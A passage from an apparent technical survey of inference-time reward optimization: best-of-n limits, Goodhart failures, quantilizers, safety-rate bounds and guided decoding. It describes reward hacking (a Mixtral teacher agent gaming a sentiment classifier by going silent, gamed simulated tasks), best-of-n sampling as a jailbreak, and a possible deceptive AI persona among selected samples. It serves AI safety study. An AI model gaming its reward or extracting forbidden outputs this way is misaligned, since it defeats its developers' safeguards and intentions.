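*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) links the size of the peak to the amount of preference data. It repeated the gold-reward design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, varying the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and trying up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which rises by only 40% over this range of $M$. Soft selection by tilting gave the same pattern.

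For the smallest proxy, plain $\ln M$ fitted about as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The difference in fit between the two formulas was clearer for the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse in every case.

Aouad and colleagues also explain the shape of the curve with a simple model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that no policy can gain more than

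$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2\rho M)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence and $\rho$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. With perfect scores, best-of-16 gains 1.77 standard deviations, close to the limit of 1.92 for its KL divergence. With real preference data, the second term sets a ceiling that extra samples can't raise. The practical advice is to let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

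### Rare errors, coverage and pessimism

A reward model can be right almost everywhere and still be a bad judge for best-of-n. Suppose that it ranks 999 of every 1,000 samples perfectly. It places the other one above all of those, for reasons unrelated to quality. If quality follows a normal distribution, these are the results:

| Samples | Chance that the selected text is a misjudged one | Average true quality |
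|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

Tests on ordinary samples would hardly notice the fault, and best-of-10,000 outputs almost nothing else.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this trade-off into a theorem. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on plain samples, and let $\pi^*$ be some better policy that best-of-n is trying to match. Their measure of coverage is

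$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which is low when the language model already produces the good answers reasonably often. If $\pi^*$ always gives the second plane wording, $C$ is $1/0.04 = 25$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough $n$, the true reward of best-of-n falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

$$\frac{C \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

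The first term shrinks with more draws because they are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows because selecting from more draws exploits more of the reward model's errors. This second term follows from the n-fold limit. Since no text becomes more than $n$ times as likely, the average squared error on selected texts is at most $n\varepsilon^2$, so the average error is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$.

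Even with the best choice of $n$, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, while that of the best possible method is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Making $\varepsilon$ a thousand times smaller therefore shrinks the bound for best-of-n by a factor of 100 and the ideal bound by a factor of 1,000. Best-of-n matches the ideal rate when $\pi^*$ never makes any text much more likely than the model does.

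Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the double role of $n$, which controls both how widely the decoder searches and how far it trusts the reward model. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It draws approximately from

$$\pi(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\lambda$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The decoder estimates $\lambda$ from a batch of samples. It then goes through a fresh batch and accepts each text with a probability proportional to its weight. Pessimism here means distrusting high scores on texts that the model rarely writes.

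The pessimistic distribution's weight rises linearly with the reward, whereas the tilted distribution's weight rises exponentially. With a reward of 1 for the second plane wording, 0 for the rest and $\beta = 0.1$, the tilted distribution gives that wording 99.9% of the probability and the pessimistic one gives it 42%. For rewards between 0 and 1, the pessimistic distribution makes no text more than $1 + 1/\beta$ times as likely as it is under the model, which is 11 times here. So $\beta$ limits the damage from errors in the reward, and raising $n$ does not loosen that limit.

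On GSM8K, with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall. However, the best $\beta$ depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, and a designer usually doesn't know either. A poor choice of $\beta$ loses some of the possible gain. The guarantee is also only a lower bound, so results that start above it can still drop towards it.

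### Heavy-tailed errors

Limiting the KL divergence may not protect enough against a flawed reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on how common extreme errors are. The paper writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$. Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

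Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent, and that $X$ has a heavy tail and $V$ a sufficiently lighter one. (The proof needs a slightly stronger condition on $X$.) Kwa and colleagues prove that

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[\,V \mid U \ge t\,] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

When the reward model's error has a heavy tail, texts selected for extremely high scores are on average no better than unselected ones, because an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error, which carries no information about the true reward $V$. The theorem covers selection by a threshold, but best-of-n with a very large $n$ should behave in much the same way, since the highest of many scores is itself extreme. If the error's tail is light enough and $V$ has no upper limit, the average true reward instead grows without limit as the threshold rises.

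A KL limit doesn't prevent the heavy-tailed failure, because a policy can make extreme errors much more common with very little KL divergence. Suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 15 points to the average proxy reward and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of an error above a million from $10^{-18}$ to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 points, but requires only 0.0003 nats. Nearly every answer stays the same, so the true reward hardly changes. If the tail shrank like $e^{-x}$, each of these changes would require about 10 nats.

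When $n$ is small, the $n$-fold limit gives protection that the KL divergence doesn't capture. The 0.15-nat policy makes some texts ten million times as likely, while best-of-2, which has a higher KL limit of 0.19 nats, can at most double the probability of any text.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly found light ones. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, although its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. These tests can't rule out rarer and larger errors, and the reward models are now old.

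Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that best-of-n will select good answers if the size of the error depends on the quality of the answer. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for those within one standard deviation of average. The error is zero on average at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go almost entirely to middling answers, because only they can get a large boost from the noise. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

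They also suggest using a bounded reward to prevent the heavy-tailed failure. This helps KL-penalised training and soft best-of-n, which depend on the size of the scores. It doesn't help ordinary best-of-n, which picks the same text as long as the order of the scores stays the same.

### Who orders the candidates

In best-of-n with a separate reward model, the language model generates the candidate texts and the reward model ranks them. Negating the reward model's scores would reverse the order of every pair of Lyon texts, even with the same language model. Using a different language model would change how often two given texts are both among the candidates, but not which of them ranks higher. If the best way to reach Lyon is a night bus and the language model never generates a text that mentions it, no reward model can select it.

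Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n with an adversarial reward can act as a jailbreak, letting an outsider get behaviour that a model's developers trained it to avoid. If a model gives a forbidden answer 0.5% of the time, an attacker who draws 500 samples and keeps the most compliant one gets such an answer 92% of the time. The forbidden answer comes from the model's own distribution, but it would be odd to call it the model's preference when the model refuses 199 times out of 200.

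Under the working definition given earlier, a preference requires that the output follow the same ranking in a changed situation. In best-of-n, the language model and the reward model can respond differently to a change. Suppose the prompt now mentions that the line to Lyon is closed, and the language model's probability of recommending the train falls from 60% to 2%. If the reward model still ranks the train first despite the closure, best-of-100 recommends the train 87% of the time.

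## Quantilizers and whether their guarantee holds for language model samples

Best-of-n can't make any text more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the model. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent designed around a limit of this kind. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by a utility function and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the best 10% of actions, while a 1-quantilizer imitates the trusted distribution. As $q$ approaches 0, the agent's choice approaches the best action that the distribution ever produces.

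Researchers call this mild optimisation, because the agent pursues a goal without fully maximising it. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, illustrates the risk of full optimisation with a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. An older remedy is satisficing, which accepts any action above a set standard. But a satisficing agent might build a second agent that maximises, since that would effectively meet the standard. A quantilizer would rarely build such an agent if the trusted distribution describes what people do and people rarely build them.

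With a language model, the trusted distribution is the model's plain samples and the utility can be a reward model's score. On the line of texts in order of score that gave best-of-n's KL limit, the quantilizer picks a random point in the last stretch of length $q$. A text that lies wholly inside the stretch gets probability $p(y \mid x)/q$, a text that straddles the boundary gets less, and every other text gets none. With the Lyon reward model that ranks the second plane wording first, the results are:

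| Text, from highest to lowest reward | Model | Quantilizer, $q=1/4$ | Best-of-4 | Quantilizer, $q=1/16$ | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane, wording 2 | 0.04 | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.640 | 0.480 |
| Train, wording 1 | 0.24 | 0.840 | 0.581 | 0.360 | 0.515 |
| Train, wording 2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.184 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Train, wording 3 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.068 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Plane, wording 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.000 |

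### The 1/q bound

Let $c(y)$ be the hidden cost of a text, meaning any harm that the utility function leaves out. Write $Q$ for the quantilizer's distribution. Since $Q(y) \le p(y)/q$ for every text,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y p(y)\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_p[c]$$

The proof assumes only that $c(y)$ is never negative, which matters because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. So the designer doesn't have to know what the harm is or which texts cause it. If one plain answer in 10,000 does a million dollars of damage, the expected cost per answer is $100, and a 1/16-quantilizer can raise it to at most $1,600.

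Taylor also proved that a quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any policy whose expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution for every non-negative cost function. Such a policy can't make any text more than $1/q$ times as likely as the trusted distribution does, because the bound would then fail for a cost function that puts all the cost on that text. So the requirement amounts to a cap on each text's probability. The quantilizer maximizes expected utility under that cap by raising the best text to its cap, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

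A decoder that always emits the same text does very badly by this standard, because it makes that text $1/p(y)$ times as likely as it is under the model. For a 100-token text with an average log-probability of $\ln 0.6$ per token, that factor is about $10^{22}$. Greedy decoding from a trusted model therefore has practically no guarantee of this kind, even though it adds no reward model. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes the same criticism of methods that maximise a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour, since they can also end up always choosing the same action.

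The bound suggests how to set $q$. Suppose the utility of a text is its rank between 0 and 1, and plain samples have an average hidden cost of 0.001 on the same scale:

| $q$ | Average utility | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 1/16 | 0.969 | 0.016 | 0.953 |
| 1/22 | 0.977 | 0.022 | 0.955 |
| 1/100 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.895 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9995 | 1.000 | −0.0005 |

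The guarantee is strongest near $q = 1/22$ and weakens on either side, much as the true reward of best-of-n rises and then falls as $n$ grows. The right $q$ depends on the average hidden cost, which the designer usually doesn't know.

### Comparison with best-of-16

Neither a 1/16-quantilizer nor best-of-16 can make a text more than 16 times as likely as it is under the model. The quantilizer's output has a mean rank of 0.969, compared with 0.941 for best-of-16, but its KL divergence from the model can reach 2.77 nats, compared with 1.84.

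Best-of-16 makes only the very highest-scoring texts 16 times as likely, and 36% of its outputs come from below the top sixteenth of the ranking. The quantilizer uses the full 16-fold increase across the whole top sixteenth. If all the harmful texts sit in the top thousandth of the ranking and fill it, both rules produce one about 1.6% of the time. If they fill the top sixteenth, the quantilizer always produces one and best-of-16 does so 64% of the time. The quantilizer is therefore the better choice for a designer who cares only about the cap. For a designer with a fixed KL allowance best-of-n is better, as the earlier comparison with a score threshold showed. (The rule that keeps drawing until a text reaches a set score is a quantilizer, provided that exactly a fraction $q$ of samples reach that score.)

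*Quantilization*, a reference page on an AI safety forum, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but an approximate version is easy to build for a language model by drawing $N$ texts, ranking them, and outputting a random one of the best $k$. Each draw has at most a $1/k$ chance of being the output, so no text becomes more than $N/k$ times as likely. This limit holds exactly even for small $N$. A random pick from the best 10 of 160 samples has a 16-fold cap and a mean rank of 0.966, close to the ideal quantilizer's. Best-of-16 is the case where $N=16$ and $k=1$.

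The mathematics therefore carries over to language models without any trouble. The difficulties lie in the word "trusted" and in the assumptions about cost.

### The model and the people it imitates

The bound compares the quantilizer with the language model. But a designer who trusts a base model because it learned from human writing is really trusting the writers, and the model may do things they never would. The smoothing Hewitt describes gives those things a small probability.

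*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this gap can be unlimited. Suppose people never take some action, a model that imitates them takes it once in 1,000 times, and a new policy copies the model exactly. The people's KL divergence from the model is 0.001 nats and the policy's is zero, but the policy's divergence from the people is infinite. The $1/q$ bound has the same weakness. If the action is harmful, the expected harm from it is zero for the people and positive for the model, so no multiple of the people's expected harm from that action can bound the model's.

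Their main theorem is about reinforcement learning with a KL limit, where the reference model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. This imitator considers every computable way of predicting human behaviour. It gives each predictor a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the predictor's program in bits, and then updates the weights on the data. Now take any predictor and write a variant that behaves identically until some event $E$ that has never happened before, and from then on pursues reward. The variant's program is longer by at most

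$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

bits. Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the utility function, and $d$ is a small constant. The third term describes a single number, the target level of utility $v$ multiplied by the probability $\xi$ that the imitator gave to the history so far.

The variant starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Both make the same predictions about everything that has happened so far, so past data can't change the ratio. When the event occurs, at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of the imitator's weight is on reward-seeking behaviour. A policy that adopts this behaviour has a divergence of at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats from the imitator, however long it continues. If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, the bound would be 13.9 nats.

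This holds even if the people in the data would never behave that way. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They looked for the same effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model wrote the student's side of a conversation while a trained agent wrote the teacher's side, and the agent earned reward when a sentiment classifier judged the student's replies to be positive. The agent's policy could diverge from plain Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier gave its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more of these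 replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it had moderate success in moving towards silence.

In both cases the agent used most of its divergence allowance in the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several silences, plain Mixtral also gives further silence a high probability, so staying silent adds very little divergence. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the plain Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often and the 20-nat agents more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence instead of the average per token.

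They also argue that the trained teacher was further from human behaviour than it was from the model. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, a policy that always does something can stay within 10 nats only if the reference does it at least once in 22,000 times. They find it implausible that one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who says "I didn't want to bother you". The guess is reasonable, but they didn't check it against data. The theory also requires that policies with nearly the highest reward have short descriptions because they maximise reward. The experiment doesn't test this, because silence is simple for other reasons.

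For a single choice, a quantilizer with a moderate $q$ is much less exposed to this problem than the trained agents were. An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to best-of-60,000, or to a quantilizer with $q$ of about 1/22,000. If the model does something once in 22,000 samples, a policy with a 10-nat allowance can do it every time, while a quantilizer with $q = 1/16$ can do it at most 0.07% of the time.

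Cohen and colleagues also propose a reference that would make the guarantee apply to people. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible predictors and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With high probability the set includes the true description of the people, in which case the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. A quantilizer built on this imitator would satisfy

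$$Q(y) \le \frac{p_{\text{pess}}(y)}{q} \le \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{q}$$

Because the lowest probabilities add up to less than one, the system sometimes has no action to take and must ask a person for help. The ideal version is impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues leave a practical approximation as an open problem.

A developer can also use the bound without making any claim about people. If the developer already accepts the risks of plain samples from its own aligned model, the bound limits how much adding a reward model can increase those risks.

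### Hidden benefits

The proof assumed that the utility function leaves out only harms. Carey studied what happens when it also leaves out benefits. In this framework, a text's true value is $U(y) + I(y)$, where $U$ is the utility that the designer wrote down and $I$ is everything missing from it. If the trusted distribution has an average $I$ of at least $-k$, and no text has an $I$ above $c$, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least

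$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{(1-q)\,c}{q}$$

With $c=0$ this is the original guarantee. When $c$ is positive, the bound gets worse quickly. Suppose 15 out of every 16 texts have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other has a hidden loss of 1,500, so the average is zero and the trusted distribution looks harmless. If the utility function ranks the harmful sixteenth first, a 1/16-quantilizer loses 1,500 every time, which is the most the formula allows.

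A reward model for health advice could create this problem if it rewarded clarity but not warnings. Most ordinary answers might include a useful warning that the clearest ones leave out. The proof would still hold if we counted a missing warning as a harm, but then ordinary answers that lack some other benefit would count as harmful too, and the quantilizer could multiply their average harm by $1/q$. Taylor recognised the general difficulty and, according to MIRI's summary, showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

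Carey shows that if hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either pure maximisation or pure imitation gives the best guarantee. The quantilizer discards the bottom of the ranking, where all the hidden benefits may lie, so every text it can still produce may have the maximum loss. Since the loss could be that large anyway, a designer might as well choose the text with the highest $U$.

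If neither losses nor benefits have a limit, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has any guarantee. Any other policy makes some texts more likely and others less likely. There may be hidden losses in the texts it favors and hidden benefits in those it makes rarer, and both can be arbitrarily large without changing the average over the trusted distribution.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments. In each of them, a learning agent received a proxy reward that differed from the true score:

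| Environment | Proxy reward | True score | What the reward-maximising agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

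The demonstrations consisted of 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded attempts respectively. Carey ranked them by the proxy reward and trained networks to imitate the top fraction. These quantilizers got better true scores than the reward-maximising agents in all three environments. But only the Hopper quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, and the Mountain Car and Pinball quantilizers did somewhat worse.

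The results don't follow the theory closely. The guarantee applies only in Pinball, because it is the only one of the three where the missing part of the reward can never be positive, yet quantilization worked best in Hopper. One reason may be that these quantilizers were only approximate. A network that imitates the top 1% of 3,835 attempts learns from about 38 examples and can do things that appear in none of them. Picking directly from a language model's samples avoids this source of error.

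### Many choices in a row

The cap applies to a single choice. If a system makes $m$ choices in a row, a particular sequence of outputs can become up to $(1/q)^m$ times as likely. Ten successive best-of-16 replies can make a sequence up to $16^{10}$, or about a trillion, times as likely. The total divergence can reach 18 nats, which is close to the larger of the two allowances in the Mixtral experiment.

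How much this matters depends on whether the harm comes from individual replies or from their combination. If each reply does its own damage, independently of the others, the expected total is still at most $1/q$ times what plain sampling would cause. If the harm comes from the combination, it can increase by much more. Suppose ten fragments of code are harmless separately but form a destructive program together. If the model includes the right fragment in each of ten replies 1% of the time, plain sampling produces the whole program with probability $10^{-20}$. If a selector raises each fragment's probability to 16%, the program appears with probability $1.1\times10^{-8}$. That is still rare, but the increase is far larger than a limit based on individual replies would suggest.

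Earlier choices also change the distribution that later ones draw from. In the Mixtral conversations, a few silences made further silence the likely continuation. When a quantilizer is applied to the tenth reply, its cap is relative to what the model would write after nine selected replies, and there may be no reason to trust the model in that situation.

Ranking whole conversations would keep the cap at $1/q$, but the designer would have to predict what the user will say. An intermediate approach works when the total harm is a sum of penalties that each depend only on the state of the world. The designer then needs to limit only how much more often the policy visits each state than the trusted policy does. When the states and the effects of every action are known, a computer can find the best such policy in polynomial time. In a conversation, though, what happens next can depend on everything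 said so far, so the state is the entire transcript and there are as many states as there are possible texts.

The same compounding occurs within a single text if the selection is made token by token. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 is roughly a 0.9-quantilizer at each step, with the model's own probability as the utility. It makes no token more than 1.11 times as likely, but a 100-token text can become about 38,000 times as likely.

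One objection to quantilizers is that they are no safer than a perfect optimiser with a very short output. If samples from the trusted distribution are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, one from the top $2^{-n}$ of the ranking will very probably turn up within a small multiple of $2^n$ draws, and its number takes only slightly more than $n$ bits to write down. An optimiser that can output that many bits can therefore name a sample as good as one that a quantilizer with $q=2^{-n}$ would pick. Conversely, if the trusted distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, the best strategy with an $n$-bit description has a probability of roughly $2^{-n}$, and a quantilizer with a slightly smaller $q$ does at least as well. By this argument, anyone who wouldn't trust a powerful optimiser with an $n$-bit output shouldn't trust the quantilizer either.

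The equivalence is least worrying when $q$ is large. With $q=1/16$, the optimiser has four bits, which is enough to choose among 16 ordinary samples but too few to describe a plan of its own. The equivalence becomes more serious over time, since a thousand such choices carry 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, which is enough for a small computer program.

### Who might have written the best samples

A language model imitates many kinds of writer. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers building a quantilizer by prompting a model to continue as a good and very capable person with a task, then sampling many times and keeping the best answer. A single sample should be about as safe as a random person who fits the description, though the prompt also fits someone who only believes themselves to be good. With many samples for a biology task, the best answer may come from the model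 imitating a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist.

Jermyn thinks a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the same extent that it is more powerful. This is consistent with the $1/q$ bound. Suppose one sample in 1,000 comes from a capable character with bad intentions, and these samples all score near the top. A 1/16-quantilizer picks one of them at most 1.6% of the time. A 1/1,000-quantilizer may pick nothing else without violating the bound, because the limit at $q = 1/1{,}000$ is 100%.

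Jermyn adds that the method uses a lot of compute for what it achieves. Sixteen samples provide four bits of selection, but 20 bits would take about a million samples, so training a larger model may be a more efficient way to get better answers.

One commenter on the post argues that this is the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that don't imitate people at all. The commenter thinks they suit tasks where the training distribution is safe and a little selection is enough. The commenter also considers unsafe training data a more important problem than the trade-off between selection and safety, and suggests training a second model on the selected outputs to reduce the compute needed.

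Another reply proposes raising the standard gradually. The developer would ask only for the work of a fairly good biologist and add the model's best outputs to its training data, so that the standard for fairly good work rises over time. Jermyn agrees that this might avoid a sudden switch to a deceptive character, but finds it plausible that a continuous path leads from an average person to a very dangerous model. The $1/q$ bound also offers little reassurance here, because each round's cap is relative to the previous round's model. Five rounds with a 16-fold cap allow about a million-fold increase over the original.

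Contrary to a third reply, the guarantee does not need an upper limit on each action's hidden cost. Under Carey's theorem, individual texts can have arbitrarily large hidden costs, provided that the average under the trusted distribution is small, but hidden benefits need an upper limit.

### Measuring how often a model is unsafe

A limit of 16 times the model's own risk is useful only if that risk is known, and unsafe answers from aligned models can be so rare that none appear in a sample. If none of $N$ independent samples is unsafe, the standard 95% confidence interval puts the true rate below about $3.7/N$. After 10,000 safe samples, the rate could still be as high as 0.037%, so the upper limit for selected answers would be 0.59%. To show that selected answers are unsafe less than once in a million, a developer would need about 59 million safe samples for each prompt.

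*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows how much plain sampling can miss. Its method searches the tree of possible continuations, prioritizing branches whose internal activations resemble those of harmful answers. It adds the exact probability of each harmful text it finds to a running total. This total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, even if the search overlooks most harmful texts.

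They applied it to one dangerous request with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct at temperature 1, with a budget of about 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, which showed only that the rate was between zero and 5.2%. The search proved that the rate was at least 4 in 10 million. At temperature 0.2, the proven minimum fell to about $4\times10^{-19}$. Lower temperatures mostly gave lower minimums, but for one prompt the minimum was higher at 0.4 than at 1. These figures are only lower limits, so they can't show that a model is safe or that lowering the temperature made it safer. They do show that a model can produce harmful answers even when none appear in a set of samples, and a reward model might rank those answers first.

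Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, estimate how many times a model can be sampled on a prompt before it gives an unsafe response. They borrow methods from studies of patient survival, where some patients outlive the trial and researchers know only that they lived at least that long. From the prompt alone, their predictor gives a number $L$, chosen so that for 90% of prompts the first unsafe response comes no earlier than the $L$-th sample. They tested it on about 30 million responses from a small Llama model to 99,442 sentence beginnings, and an automatic classifier flagged toxic language. The share of prompts that met the bound stayed close to the 90% target.

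If a decoder draws fewer than $L$ samples and the prediction is right, no candidate is unsafe, so no reward model can pick an unsafe one, however flawed its ranking. But the 90% is an average over prompts, and Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold within a particular group, such as the prompts that look safest.

Both methods also need a way to recognise an unsafe answer, such as a word list, a trained classifier or a person. The $1/q$ bound was attractive because it covers harms that nobody has thought to describe, but no classifier can count those harms in the model's samples.

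## Steering each token with a classifier or reward model

Best-of-n and quantilizers rank texts after the model has finished them. A decoder can also use a classifier or reward model as the model writes, by raising the probability of tokens likely to lead to a good text. Researchers call this guided or controlled decoding. For an attribute that a text either has or lacks, the correct rule for adjusting the probabilities follows from Bayes' theorem.

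Let $a$ mean that the finished text has the attribute. Then

$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, a) = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; P(a \mid x, y_{\le t})}{P(a \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the probabilities. The decoder multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if that token comes next, then rescales the results to sum to one.

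That chance is a forecast that assumes the model will write the rest of the text by plain sampling. In reinforcement learning, the expected future reward from a given point is called a value function. The forecast is a value function for a reward of 1 if the finished text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't.

If the classifier gave the exact probability, at every token, that the finished text will have the attribute, guided decoding would sample from the model's own distribution restricted to texts with that attribute. Sampling without guidance until a text has the attribute would give the same distribution, but it takes many samples when such texts are rare, while guided decoding generates only one.

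### Steering the trip to Lyon

Suppose we want an answer that mentions the price, and only the first train wording and the second plane wording mention it. The chance that the answer mentions the price is 0.4 after "train" and 0.1 after "plane". Multiplying these chances by the model's probabilities for the two words gives $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ and $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.28, makes them probabilities again, and the probability of "train" rises from 0.6 to $0.24/0.28 \approx 0.857$.

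A classifier that can judge only finished texts has no opinion about the first token and leaves "train" at 0.6. At the next token it can see which wordings mention the price, and it rules out the others:

| Text | Model | Correct forecast | Classifier for finished texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, wording 1 (price) | 0.24 | 0.857 | 0.6 |
| Train, wording 2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Train, wording 3 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
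| Plane, wording 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Plane, wording 2 (price) | 0.04 | 0.143 | 0.4 |
| KL divergence from the model (nats) | 0 | 1.27 | 1.47 |

Both decoders always mention the price, but the second recommends the plane almost three times as often as it should. It also makes the second plane wording ten times as likely as it is under the model, while the correct forecast makes no text more than 3.6 times as likely.

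This happens because the probabilities are rescaled at each step, which is also why per-token temperature differs from per-text temperature. Once the text begins with "plane", the rescaled probabilities no longer reflect that only a tenth of the plane texts qualified. The look-ahead factor $\zeta$ in power sampling is also a forecast of this kind, but it uses the text's own probability instead of the attribute.

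### Training the forecast

In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a small classifier to make the forecast. They took finished texts with known labels and gave every prefix of each text the label of the whole, so the classifier learned how often texts with a given prefix end up with the attribute. FUDGE needs only the language model's output probabilities, and for speed it rescores only the 200 most probable tokens at each step.

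One task was to complete rhyming couplets. In one example, the second line had to be exactly ten syllables long and rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, the decoder could have written "clear", but the rhyme would have come two syllables too early. It wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable.

In another task, GPT-2 Medium had to write about a topic given as a list of words. Yang and Klein counted related words that weren't on the list. FUDGE's texts averaged 0.59 of these words, compared with 0.22 for the unguided model. A simpler method that only raised the probability of the listed words at the next token averaged 0.14, because it tended to repeat those words. Human raters still judged 49% of the simpler method's texts to be on topic, compared with 75% of FUDGE's. They rated the simpler method's fluency 2.5 out of 5 and FUDGE's 4.2.

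Labelling every token with the outcome of one text makes training noisy. "Train" gets the label 1 in two fifths of the Lyon texts that begin with it and 0 in the rest, but never the correct value of 0.4. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) criticises this practice and proposes that only the combined prediction over a whole text should match its reward. It reports better value estimates and results. The older method's weakness is the amount of data it needs, since the average of many such labels is the correct forecast.

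### Language models as guides

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two small language models as the guide. They trained an expert, $P^+$, on text with the wanted attribute and an anti-expert, $P^-$, on text without it. The decoder then samples from

$$\tilde{P}(y_t) \propto p(y_t)\left(\frac{P^+(y_t)}{P^-(y_t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where every probability is conditional on the text so far and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

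This method resembles the Bayes rule but steers harder. If the two guides were perfect, their ratio would measure how much a token changes the *odds* of the attribute, not its probability. Suppose 99% of continuations are inoffensive after one word and 90% after another. The Bayes rule favours the first word by a factor of 1.1. The odds are 99 to 1 and 9 to 1, so this method favours it by a factor of 11 when $\alpha = 1$ and 121 when $\alpha = 2$. Liu and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$ against toxic language, a value they chose by weighing toxicity against fluency.

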